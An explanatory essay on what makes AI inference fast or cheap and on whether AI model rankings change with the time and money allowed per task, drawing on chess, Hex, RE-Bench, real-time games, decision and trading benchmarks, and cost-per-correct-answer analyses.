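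Processing a prompt costs less per token than generating a reply. The chip has the whole prompt at the start, so it can process its tokens together and spend more of its time on arithmetic. Erdil estimates that chips use their arithmetic units three to five times as fully when reading prompts as when writing replies, which is one reason companies charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

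Batching saves money because users share the model's weights, but each conversation has its own record, called a cache, which the chip reads for every new token. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, the cache of a 100,000-token conversation is 36 gigabytes, and an H100 needs about 11 milliseconds to read it. At $3 per chip-hour, that reading alone costs about $9 per million new tokens at any batch size, since each extra user adds another cache. DeepSeek-V3 uses a method that does more arithmetic but has a cache about a sixth as large. The cheapest design therefore depends on whether people will use the model for short questions or long projects.

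### Why adding chips eventually slows the answer

To exceed 206 tokens a second with this model, the provider has to divide the weights among several chips so that each has less to read. Each layer needs the result of the one before, so the chips can't save time by working on different layers of the same token. They have to split the work within each layer and combine their partial results before the next step can start.

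Erdil counts four of these exchanges per layer. In each one, the results travel twice around a ring of chips, and each hop takes about a millionth of a second. The weights of a layer form a grid, which the provider can cut in both directions, so each ring contains only about the square root of the total number of chips. For a group of *n* chips with the batch size set to 303, the time per token becomes

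2*Lkt*(√*n* − 1) + *pN*/(*nB*),

where *L* is the number of layers (32 for this model), *k* is the number of exchanges per layer and *t* is the time per hop. The first term is the time spent on messages, which grows with *n*, and the second is the time spent reading weights, which shrinks.

| Chips | Reading | Messages | Total per token | Tokens per second | Cost per token (one chip = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
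| 1 | 4.85 ms | 0 | 4.85 ms | 206 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.21 ms | 0.26 ms | 1.47 ms | 681 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 0.44 ms | 0.59 ms | 1.03 ms | 967 | 2.3 |
| 64 | 0.08 ms | 1.79 ms | 1.87 ms | 535 | 25 |
| 400 | 0.01 ms | 4.86 ms | 4.88 ms | 205 | 402 |

Eleven chips give the fastest reply, and 400 chips are as slow as one. The reply times in the last rows are too high, because with hundreds of chips engineers would replace the rings with a branching arrangement that needs fewer hops. Even then, extra chips would stop helping at some point.

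The formula also gives the chip time a token should use at top speed. Adding 1% more chips cuts the time spent reading weights by about 1% and increases the time spent on messages by about 0.5%. The total time is therefore shortest when messages take twice as long as reading. At that point each chip spends a third of its time reading weights and two-thirds waiting for messages, so a token uses about three times as much chip time as it would on one chip that read constantly. For Llama 3 8B the ratio is only 2.3, because the group of chips is small, and it approaches three for larger models.

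If this were accurate, a provider would have little reason to offer slow service, because customers could have nearly five times the speed for 2.3 times the cost. Erdil himself calls the result unrealistic, because the formula counts the time messages take to travel but assumes the connections can carry any amount of data at once.

### What speed costs in practice

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, runs an open benchmark called InferenceX that measures the trade-off between speed and cost on real machines. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that, for one configuration in August 2026, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the output per chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. At $3 per chip-hour, this raises the cost of a million tokens from about $0.14 to $4.17, or about 30 times as much for ten times the speed.

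Dividing the output per chip by the speed per user gives the number of users each chip served at once, which shows how much the batch shrank. If both figures count only output tokens, each chip served about 236 users at the slow setting and fewer than one at the fast setting. Erdil's simple formula gives such a small penalty because it keeps 303 requests in the batch even at top speed.

Real providers have to shrink the batch because every request adds data to every exchange. Erdil calculates that a batch of 100 adds about 16 millionths of a second per exchange on a machine with eight H100s, for a model that represents each token by 10,000 numbers. Over the 128 exchanges of a 32-layer model, this adds about 2 milliseconds, twice the total time per token in the eleven-chip row.

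The simple formula also omits fixed delays. Starting each small program on a chip takes about 4 millionths of a second, and setting up each exchange takes nearly 7. Over 128 exchanges, these delays add about 1.4 milliseconds, which lowers Llama 3 8B's top speed from 967 to about 410 tokens a second. Erdil found that the fastest provider using Nvidia chips in 2024 reached about 400. With these delays included, top speed costs about 5.5 times the minimum with 303 requests in the batch and 55 times the minimum with 30, so a measured factor of 30 is unsurprising.

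Some of that cost comes from software. A graphics chip normally runs a network as thousands of small programs called kernels, and has to launch each one and clear up after it. An eight-chip server of Nvidia B200s could in theory read the weights of GLM-5, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, about 3,000 times a second. Conventional software is far slower than this because the chips spend so much time starting and stopping kernels. A program called TileRT instead turns the whole network into one kernel that never stops running. In SemiAnalysis's tests with prompts and replies of 1,000 tokens each, TileRT reached 494 tokens a second for one user with 8-bit weights. The best conventional result was 136 with 8-bit weights and 256 with 4-bit weights, which take half as long to read.

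TileRT serves only one request at a time. With 8,000-token prompts, it gave its user 340 tokens a second and processed about 160 tokens a second per chip, including input. A conventional system serving twelve users gave each 154 tokens a second and processed about 240 per chip. So TileRT was faster for each user but did less work per chip. SemiAnalysis found that TileRT could be up to twice as fast for the same cost per output token, so better software improved part of the frontier between speed and cost without removing the trade-off.

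The best point on the frontier depends on how much customers value speed. Erdil assumes that a token's value to a customer is proportional to its speed raised to a power α, and that providers choose the setting with the highest value per dollar. If α is 0, customers don't value speed and providers choose the cheapest setting. He needed an α of about 3 to match the speeds that providers offered in 2024, which would mean that customers valued a token arriving twice as fast about eight times as much. That is a rough average over many kinds of customer, and a company processing a million documents overnight probably has an α near 0.

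### The same weights, served faster

The simplest way to sell speed is to run the same network with fewer requests per chip. Anthropic says fast mode for its Claude models runs the same model, configured to put speed ahead of cost, with no change in quality. It recommends fast mode for live debugging and quick rounds of code changes, and standard mode for long tasks that run unattended.

The price of fast mode fell sharply during 2026. In March, Dogwiz blog's *Fast Mode* (2026) reported that fast mode for Claude Opus cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model's fast mode cost $16 and $80, twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed.

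In Erdil's terms, a customer gains from fast mode if 2.5 to the power α is greater than the price ratio. At six times the price, α had to exceed about 1.96, but at twice the price it only has to exceed about 0.76. Someone who would pay exactly twice as much for a token that arrives twice as fast has an α of 1, so they would have lost by buying fast mode at six times the price but gain by buying it at twice the price.

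The large drop in price doesn't show that the cost fell as much. If cost rose steadily along the curve that SemiAnalysis measured, 2.5 times the speed would cost about 3.8 times as much. That is more than Anthropic now charges for it and less than it charged in March. Real curves are flatter in some places than in others, and a company's standard prices may include enough profit that it can add only a small surcharge for speed. Scarcity probably also affected the price, since the early fast mode had a waiting list. SemiAnalysis thinks that fast modes may earn higher profit margins than ordinary service.

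OpenAI's prices have the same ambiguity. In July 2026 it renamed its priority service Fast mode and raised the speed for GPT-5.6 Sol to as much as 2.5 times standard. *Fast mode* lists the price as twice the standard rate, or $8 and $40, and describes the pricing of GPT-5.6 Sol as promotional. OpenAI also sold reliability, and *Fast mode for API Customers* sets a target of more than 80 tokens a second 99% of the time, which matters to customers who care more about the slowest reply than the average one.

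Speculative decoding can also increase speed by combining a large model with a small one. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them all in a single pass, which is possible because the whole draft already exists. The large model accepts each token with a probability that depends on how probable that token is under each model, and it replaces the first rejected token. This rule gives every possible reply exactly the same probability as if the large model had written it alone.

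Suppose the large model takes 10 milliseconds per pass and the small one takes 1 millisecond. If the small model drafts five tokens and the large one accepts each with probability 0.8, a round takes 15 milliseconds and produces about 3.4 tokens on average by Erdil's formula. Each token then takes about 4.5 milliseconds instead of 10. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding can double the speed of a large model at the same cost. Here an engineer can combine a fast program with a slow one and get something better than the slow one alone, using little more than the extra memory needed to store the small model.

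Switching between speeds during a task is more expensive. Claude's fast and standard modes keep separate caches, so a customer who turns on fast mode halfway through a conversation pays the full fast input price for everything said so far. For a 500,000-token conversation with Fable 5.2, that is $8. Reading the same text from the cache at standard speed would cost about $0.10. A program that alternated between modes at every step would lose much of the benefit, so the customer does better to choose one at the start.

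### The same weights on a different chip

Cerebras, an American chip company, reduces the time spent reading memory by making one chip from a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that other manufacturers cut into many chips. Its WSE-3 has 900,000 processor cores, with 44 gigabytes of memory spread among them. According to Cerebras (2026), the cores together can read 21,000 trillion bytes a second. At that rate they could read the entire memory in about 2 millionths of a second, while an H100 needs about 24 thousandths of a second to read its 80 gigabytes.

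In August 2026, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol on these chips to a small group of customers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a top speed of 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. Cerebras stated that the weights, precision and reasoning settings were the same as in OpenAI's standard service.

The model is too big for one wafer, so Cerebras splits it across several, each holding a block of consecutive layers. Each wafer keeps its weights in place and passes its results for a token to the next wafer. Only one wafer works on a given reply at a time, so the others are idle unless they are processing other customers' tokens. A fast reply for one person therefore still requires a lot of hardware, and the owner needs enough customers to keep it busy.

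Complete tasks speed up by less than a factor of 14. Ultrafast finished a sample of professional tasks, such as legal and financial documents, 5.6 times as fast as the standard service, and questions from the exam-style benchmark Humanity's Last Exam 6.9 times as fast. If token production sped up by the full factor of 14, Amdahl's law implies that it took up roughly 88% and 92% of the original time. The rest went to other things, such as running tools. Earlier in the year, OpenAI found that real-time work required cutting delays in the rest of the system as well as a fast model. It halved the wait for the first token by rewriting parts of its software and keeping a connection open between its servers and the user's computer.

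Ordinary chips soon competed with specialised ones. In *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, Harris (2026) announced on October 1 that the Ultrafast mode of GPT-6 Astra ran on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, at up to eight times the standard speed. OpenAI had used its own models to improve the software that runs on those chips. The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, launched in November with an Ultrafast mode, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*. Xiaomi and Z.ai have also used TileRT to build fast services on GPUs they already owned.

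SemiAnalysis argues that most buyers need a fast level of service more than fast machines. A company with a pool of GPUs can assign more of them to quick replies in the morning and more to cheap bulk work at night. A company that buys specialised chips fixes this split when it places the order, and if it guesses wrong, it leaves expensive machines idle or turns away customers who would have paid for speed. SemiAnalysis accepts that specialised chips still reach the highest speeds, because Cerebras serves a model with 70 billion weights faster than any eight-GPU server can, however good its software.

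### A smaller or shallower model

In February 2026, before it offered Sol on Cerebras chips, OpenAI released a smaller model for the same hardware. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a reduced version of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that produces more than 1,000 tokens a second. OpenAI tuned it to make small, targeted edits and not to run tests unless asked, so it also works differently from the larger model. In August, OpenAI wrote that until then real-time speed had usually meant choosing a smaller or more specialised model.

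Small models are faster because the chip has fewer weights to read and fewer layers to compute. Erdil's rule of thumb is that top speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights. If a model with 8 billion weights runs at 400 tokens a second, one with 70 billion should run at about 135 and one with 405 billion at about 56. He found these figures matched the fastest services on Nvidia chips in 2024. Under this rule, doubling the speed on the same hardware requires cutting three-quarters of the weights.

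A provider can also keep all the weights and round them to fewer bits. In Erdil's calculations for Llama 3 70B, reducing each weight from 16 bits to 4 raises the speed from 83 to 122 tokens a second and cuts the cost from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens. Rounding changes the weights slightly and may make the answers worse, so it falls somewhere between changing a setting and changing the model. That is why Cerebras stated that it had not reduced Sol's precision.

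Two networks with the same number of weights can differ in speed. The number of weights grows with the number of layers and with the square of their width, which is how many numbers represent each token. A network with 80 layers and a width of 8,000 has as many weights as one with 20 layers and a width of 16,000. Both need about the same arithmetic per token, so a provider that only wants cheap tokens has little reason to prefer either. At top speed, however, the time per token in Erdil's formula is proportional to the two-thirds power of the number of layers if the number of weights is fixed. The 20-layer network is about 2.5 times as fast by this formula because it needs a quarter as many exchanges between chips.

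The shallow network also has only a quarter as many sequential steps to compute each token. Whether that makes it worse depends on the task, and Erdil's calculation covers only speed. But the calculation shows how a designer who needs fast answers could choose a different network from one who needs cheap answers, even if both networks had the same number of weights.

The same money can also buy either speed or a more capable model. Fast mode for Claude Opus 5.5 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, the same as Fable 5.2 at its standard price. Fable scores higher on nearly all the benchmarks in Anthropic's comparison of the two. For example, it scores 49.1% against Opus's 45.5% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0. For the same price, a customer can have either Fable at its standard speed or Opus at up to 2.5 times its standard speed.

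### Settings, machines or minds

During 2026, the main difference between OpenAI's fast and standard products shifted from the network to the hardware, and then largely to software and settings. In February, its fastest service needed both a smaller network and a Cerebras wafer. In August, the wafer ran the company's strongest network at the time, at three-quarters of February's speed. By October, ordinary GPUs were running a newer network at up to eight times its standard speed.

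A company can now usually serve one network at any speed from about 50 to several hundred tokens a second, depending on what the customer will pay. The network that gives the best answers at the slow end of this range can often give them at the fast end too. A network whose only advantage was speed loses that advantage once the better network runs as fast. This is evidence against the idea that every budget needs its own system.

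Different levels of service still have different performance profiles. Ultrafast dominates standard service when only time is limited, because it gives answers of the same quality sooner, while standard service dominates when only money is limited, because it gives them for less. Neither dominates when both are limited. If intelligence belongs to the weights, the two services are equally intelligent. They are also equally intelligent by Legg and Hutter's measure, which doesn't depend on speed. Bounded optimality applies to a program running on a particular machine, including its delays, so the two services could rank differently by that standard.

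The shortest deadlines require a different system, whatever settings a large model uses. The network that balances Figure's humanoid robot has to respond every millisecond. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 750 tokens a second, takes 1.3 milliseconds to produce a single token. No faster version of Sol on current hardware could replace the balance network.

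## Do AI rankings change with the time and money allowed?

Quick and Slow swap ranks because their performance profiles cross. To show that real systems do the same, a tester has to give two of them the same task at several budgets. Comparing them on two tasks with different deadlines is weaker evidence, because one system may suit one task better. The crossing must also occur at a budget that someone would choose. Companies sell small, fast models such as Codex-Spark, which suggests that buyers encounter such crossings. Researchers have also looked for them directly in games, research tasks and simulated workplaces.

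### Chess and Hex

In the 1990s, chess programs did better against grandmasters in fast games than in slow ones. In August 1994, Chess Genius, a program running on a personal computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a two-game match with 25 minutes per player. In February 1996, IBM's much more powerful Deep Blue lost to him 4–2 at tournament speed, which allows several hours a game. Two games are weak evidence and the machines differed, but people seem to have gained more from extra time than programs did. An improved Deep Blue won a rematch at tournament speed in 1997. By then, the best player would have needed more time than a normal game allows to overtake the best machine.

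AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network picks out promising moves, so it examined only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match at one minute a move, in which AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. AlphaZero also gained more strength than Stockfish from extra thinking time, so it's possible that Stockfish would lead at very short times.

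Some critics objected that a fixed minute per move put Stockfish at a disadvantage, implying that the ranking depended on the time limit. DeepMind then ran a longer match, with three hours per game and 15 more seconds for each move. Stockfish also got 32 gigabytes of memory for storing positions instead of one. AlphaZero won again, though by a smaller margin, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws, according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

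The researchers also cut AlphaZero's time while keeping Stockfish's the same. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time. Stockfish began to outscore it only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero, according to Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018). In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, AlphaZero won 46% of its games against the champion program Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's time.

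These handicaps measure how far apart two profiles are along the time axis, and they also help compare programs that run on different hardware. Both chess programs had 44 ordinary processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four of Google's AI chips. At these budgets, AlphaZero would still have won for the same money as long as its machine cost less than ten times as much per hour as its opponent's.

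In the board game Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied how many positions they examined before each move, from 1 to 512. On the largest board, networks trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much computation during play.

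When extra training reduces the computation needed for each move, the program that needs the least total computation depends on how many moves it will play. Suppose program A takes 100 units of computation to train and 1.5 units for each move. Program B plays equally well, but takes 1,000 units to train and 0.1 units for each move. Over *n* moves, A uses 100 + 1.5*n* units and B uses 1,000 + 0.1*n*, so A uses less up to about 640 moves and B uses less after that.

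Once both are trained, B is better at any thinking budget that lets its network evaluate the position at least once. If that evaluation takes too long, only a smaller network can move in time. The factor of fifteen may apply only to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar gains from extra training in the board games Connect Four and Pentago, but it cites Jones for the trade-off between training and thinking.

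### AI agents and human researchers

In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. *RE-Bench* (2025) reports that 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%.

AI agents outscored human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead of the best agent, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high, according to a summary published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, and much more cheaply, but extra time helped them less. The 32 hours were a total over several attempts, so that result doesn't show how well one person or one agent would use 32 hours in a row.

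Agents have improved a lot since then. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists pass-or-fail results from METR's later runs on the same seven tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62%, and Opus 4.6, from early 2026, passed 97%. These rates are not on the same scale as the experts' scores, and they don't show how the agents did with different time limits.

Still, when an agent passes nearly every time, people can't score much higher on the benchmark. METR had the same problem with its original estimates of how long a task AI can complete. Most of the tasks behind those estimates took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). RE-Bench has no tasks that take people days or weeks, so it can't show whether people still overtake the best agents at some longer time limit.

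### Games that do not wait

Coding tasks mostly don't change while the model is thinking, and *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls such environments synchronous. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that continue while the model thinks. Each game advances one step whenever the model has produced a set number of tokens. If the model hasn't chosen an action by then, the game makes a default move. Lowering the number of tokens per step from 32,000 to 4,000 increases the time pressure without changing the hardware.

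They compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V3 answers briefly and chooses a move at every step. R1 reasons at length, often while several steps pass. In *Snake*, the player steers a growing snake towards apples that disappear after a while, and loses by hitting a wall or the snake's own body. Scores are scaled so that 1 is the highest any player reached.

| Tokens allowed per move | V3 | R1 | Both in parallel |
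|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 16,000 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 8,000 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| 4,000 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

In a snake game, R1 scores twice as much as V3 when the game is slow and almost nothing when it is fast. In the fast game, the snake has moved by the time R1 finishes a plan, and following the plan can steer it into a wall. V3 always finishes within the limit, so its score doesn't change with the game's speed. The ranking of the two models also reverses in a road-crossing game and a cooking game, in both cases at a speed that allows somewhere between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens per move.

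The ranking of two settings of the same network can reverse in the same way. On a harder version of *Snake*, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on scored 0.74 at 32,000 tokens per move and 0.06 at 8,000. With reasoning off, it scored 0.26 at both. A reversal like this is a reason to turn reasoning on or off rather than change models.

The last column of the table shows the results of combining the two models. R1 reasons without stopping, while V3 chooses every move from the latest state of the game and can read R1's unfinished reasoning. Across three games and four time limits, the pair beat both V3 alone and R1 alone in 8 of 12 cases. It also beat them in all three games when the two models had to share limited computing capacity. But in *Snake*, R1 alone did better than the pair with the longest time limit, and V3 alone did better with the shortest, so the combination was not always best.

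On DeepSeek's own service each token took about 0.047 seconds. The crossing in *Snake*, where long reasoning starts to do better, therefore fell between roughly 13 and 25 minutes per move, which is far slower than any real game. At 750 tokens a second, the top speed OpenAI gave for its Ultrafast service, the same token counts would take 21 and 43 seconds. Faster chips shorten the deadline at which the crossing happens, but they don't remove it, because it depends on how many tokens each way of playing needs.

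### Decisions that go out of date

Smaller models overtake the newest ones when deadlines are a few seconds long. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) studies software that keeps applying a model's latest decision until a new one arrives. In one of its eight simulated scenarios, a call-centre program must pause its recording while a customer reads out card details. Each scenario has 60 updates, and the score is the share of time the software applies the right decision.

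When delay didn't count, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort made the right decision for 99.9% of the updates, taking about 2.35 seconds to respond. Jev, a specialised decision model from TypeSafe, was right for 62.4% of them but took 0.23 seconds.

A short formula accounts for most of what follows. Each time the right decision changes, the software goes on applying the old one for as long as the model takes to respond. If a scenario lasts T seconds and contains K stretches during which the right decision stays the same, a model with accuracy U and response time L is right for about

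U × (1 − KL/T)

of the time. The scenarios have about 23 such stretches on average. With 8 seconds between updates, a scenario lasts 480 seconds, and the formula gives 0.89 for Astra and 0.62 for Jev. Lin and Wang found 0.875 and 0.616. As the updates come faster, Astra's share falls quickly and Jev's barely changes. The formula puts the crossing at about 2.3 seconds between updates. That figure is rough, because at such short intervals some of Astra's responses arrive after the right decision has changed again.

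Lin and Wang also combine all the intervals from 0.5 to 8 seconds into one score that gives equal weight to each doubling of the interval. Jev leads Astra on that score, 58.5% to 49.5%. If each second counts equally instead, long intervals get more weight and Astra leads, so the order depends on the weighting, as it did with Quick and Slow.

Switching off reasoning made two models faster, but it raised one's combined score and lowered the other's. GPT-5.6 Terra responded 0.77 seconds sooner, and its score rose from 52.1% to 55.5%. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by half, and its score dropped from 45.5% to 30.9%.

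The best system was again a pair. A fast decision model from the search company Perplexity scored 63.4% alone and 69.5% when Astra corrected it, more than any single model scored under any of the seven weightings that Lin and Wang tried. A pair can score lower than its faster model alone if it has a poor rule for deciding which answer to keep. With one second between updates, Jev scored 56.7% alone but 49.4% when paired with a slower model whose late answers could replace Jev's newer ones. Lin and Wang calculated all these scores from recordings made at 2-second intervals, and they calculated the pairs' scores from separate recordings without running the two models together.

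### Trading and fighting

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on two tasks with different time pressure. The first was simulated trading of Nvidia and Amazon shares, using prices from one day in August 2024. When a profitable gap opened, the faster a model responded, the better the price it got. The second was the video game *Street Fighter*.

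The largest model tested, with 14 billion parameters, did best at trading. It responded in 0.80 seconds and gained 23% over the day. A model half its size responded in 0.39 seconds but lost 13%, because it made poor trades quickly. In *Street Fighter*, a model with 3 billion parameters did best, responding in about 0.2 seconds. The 7-billion-parameter model was too slow, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model was faster but chose worse moves. The game carries out only about five actions a second, so responding much faster than 0.2 seconds brings no advantage.

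The trading and fighting tasks differ in more than their deadlines, so this result shows only that the best model size depends on the task. *Street Fighter* needs little strategy, and the researchers gave models with fewer than 7 billion parameters extra worked examples, which may have helped the 3-billion-parameter model win.

A second experiment is cleaner because it kept the task and the network the same, and it found that the best version was neither the most accurate nor the fastest. Kang and colleagues rounded some of the 14-billion-parameter model's layers from 8 bits to 4 to make it faster. With a fifth of the layers rounded, it responded in 0.71 seconds and its gain rose to 26.5%. With two-fifths rounded, it responded in 0.62 seconds and gained only 13%, and with more rounded it earned nothing. At full 16-bit precision, it took 1.3 seconds and gained 17%.

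### The cost of one correct answer

Someone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one can buy cheap attempts until one succeeds. If each attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, they need 1/R attempts on average, so a correct answer costs C/R on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses this figure to compare language models with each other and with hiring a human expert.

Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per attempt and solves 20% of a set of easy problems, while a large one costs 10 cents and solves 90%. A correct answer then costs, on average, 5 cents from the small model and about 11 cents from the large one. If the small model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts and the large one half the time, a correct answer costs $10 from the small model and 20 cents from the large one.

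Small models were cheapest for basic arithmetic and other simple quantitative tasks, large models for tasks that need a lot of knowledge, and models that reason at length for complex quantitative problems, even though each of their tokens costs more. For the complex problems, the lowest cost of a correct answer roughly halved every few months. Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer improved accuracy a little, but rarely enough to justify the extra cost.

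*Cost-of-Pass* ranks all models by a single number for any one kind of task because it leaves out delay and assumes that checking an answer is free. If checking each attempt in the example above costs 5 cents, a correct answer to an easy problem costs 30 cents from the small model and about 17 cents from the large one. The large model becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about 1.6 cents. An automated code test may cost less than that, but having a lawyer read a contract costs more.

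Cost per task is more informative than price per token, because models differ in how many tokens they use. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Google's Neon scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable higher over all its tests combined. A company that only wants code therefore has a good reason to choose Neon, but Fable may be worth the extra cost to one that wants the best overall performance.

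### Bigger tasks or more effort

The cost of running AI systems on each task has risen steeply since models began to reason at length. A system's cost per task may grow because it is doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or because it costs more to run on tasks of the same size.

Suppose a person costs $100 an hour. A system that spends $5 on a half-hour task and $100 on a ten-hour task costs a tenth as much as the person on both. A system that needs $600 for the ten-hour task costs 60% as much. If a new model manages longer tasks only by raising its cost from 10% to 60% of the person's, that kind of improvement can't happen many times before the model costs as much as the person. The improvement can continue if the model manages longer tasks at the same 10%.

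The ranking of two AI systems can depend on how much money is allowed per task. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour. System A costs 2% as much as a person on tasks of up to two hours and fails on anything longer, however much it spends. System B costs 10% as much as a person on tasks of up to twenty hours. With $10 per task, A can do two-hour tasks and B only one-hour tasks. At $20 both can do two-hour tasks, and at $100 B can do ten-hour tasks while A is still limited to two-hour ones. Ranked by the longest task each can finish, A is ahead below $20 and B is ahead above it. A test made up entirely of one-hour tasks would show only that A costs a fifth as much as B.

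Real systems don't follow such straight lines. A person who works on a project for a week learns what the client wants, and a system without that knowledge may spend heavily on the wrong approach. Its costs would then grow faster than the length of the task.

### Rankings that stay the same

In some experiments, AI rankings stay the same at every budget. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) used AI agents to write 100 small games that need quick responses, such as entering a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. They also made a version of each game with the same task but no need for speed.

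| Model | Live games passed | Games passed without time pressure | Cost per live attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 9% | 66% | $4.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 8% | 58% | $2.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5% | 57% | $6.40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1% | 17% | $0.07 |

High effort beat low effort both at normal speed and when the games paused while Astra thought. The advantage was 17 points in the paused games and one point at normal speed, though a difference of one game in a hundred may be chance. When Aggarwal and Welleck slowed the live games down, Astra improved steadily, passing 17% of them at a quarter of normal speed and 48% at a sixteenth. It passed 75% of the paused games.

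Dividing cost by pass rate gives a different order. Luna costs $7 for each live game passed, Astra $35 at low effort and $50 at the highest, and Opus $128. But the formula C/R works only if every attempt has the same chance of success. Luna passed one game in a hundred, most likely because that game was easy for it, so a buyer who kept retrying Luna on the other 99 would probably pay for many failures.

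One of the researchers also played 20 of the live games without having seen them before and passed nine, five times Astra's rate, in less than a third of the time. The researcher played only at normal speed, so the experiment doesn't show whether Astra would overtake them in slower games.

When Astra could write code, its pass rate in the live games rose from 9% to 31%. It wrote scripts that found the moving keys on the screen and clicked them within 0.2 seconds. Like working out a balancing rule in advance, writing a script helps only where the model can foresee what the script will have to do.

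Six of these experiments, from DeepMind's chess matches to Aggarwal and Welleck's games, tested the same systems on the same task at several time budgets. The systems' ranking reversed in three of them: RE-Bench, the *Snake* experiments and StreamDecisionBench. It stayed the same in chess, in Hex above the minimum thinking time, and in the 100 small games. Three out of six is not an estimate of how often rankings reverse in general, because researchers who test time pressure tend to choose deadlines and models for which time matters.

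Speed helps explain why the order reversed in some comparisons but not others. Where it reversed, the side that did better with plenty of time was much slower. R1 needs many more tokens than V3, Astra takes ten times as long as Jev, and human experts write and test code far more slowly than agents. Where the order stayed the same, the stronger system usually didn't need more time. In Lin and Wang's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra responded slightly sooner than the older GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort. It was also more accurate and scored higher in all four kinds of work.

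Progress often produces this second situation, since a newer model can be both better and cheaper than an older one. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT estimated from the prices of freely downloadable models that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls by a factor of three to ten each year. At that rate, a model that costs half as much as an equally good rival is ahead by about four to eight months of progress. Their estimate covers cost but not speed, because they used the lowest price any provider charged for each model, and the cheapest services are often slow.

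## Why do AI test scores rise together?

When a new model is both better and cheaper than an old one, it is usually better at nearly everything, from algebra to writing code. The research group Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, rank the same models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means that one order doesn't help predict the other. The correlation was almost as high between tests of different kinds, such as maths and coding (0.68), as between tests of the same kind (0.79).

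The tendency of AI test scores to rise together is the best evidence for a single scale of intelligence. Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago and summarise it with a general factor, a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the variation across many tests.

### How to extract a general factor

Suppose five models take three tests, with these invented scores.

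| Model | Coding | Maths | Reading | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The average on each test is 60. If we guess 60 for all fifteen scores, the squared errors add up to 3,000. If we instead guess each model's own average for all its scores, they add up to 600. One number per model therefore accounts for 80% of the variation.

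Principal component analysis does this systematically, by finding the weighted sum of the test scores that accounts for the most variation. Here the three weights are equal because every pair of tests has the same correlation, 0.7. The method then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Factor analysis is similar, but it first sets aside the part of each score that is specific to one test.

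Models A, B and C have the same average score, although A is the best of the three at reading, B at maths and C at coding. A factor can account for 80% of the variation in scores across all five models and still not help in choosing between these three.

### The general factor in AI benchmarks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, school maths, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first principal component, a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The second mainly reflected maths and programming, and the third mainly programming.

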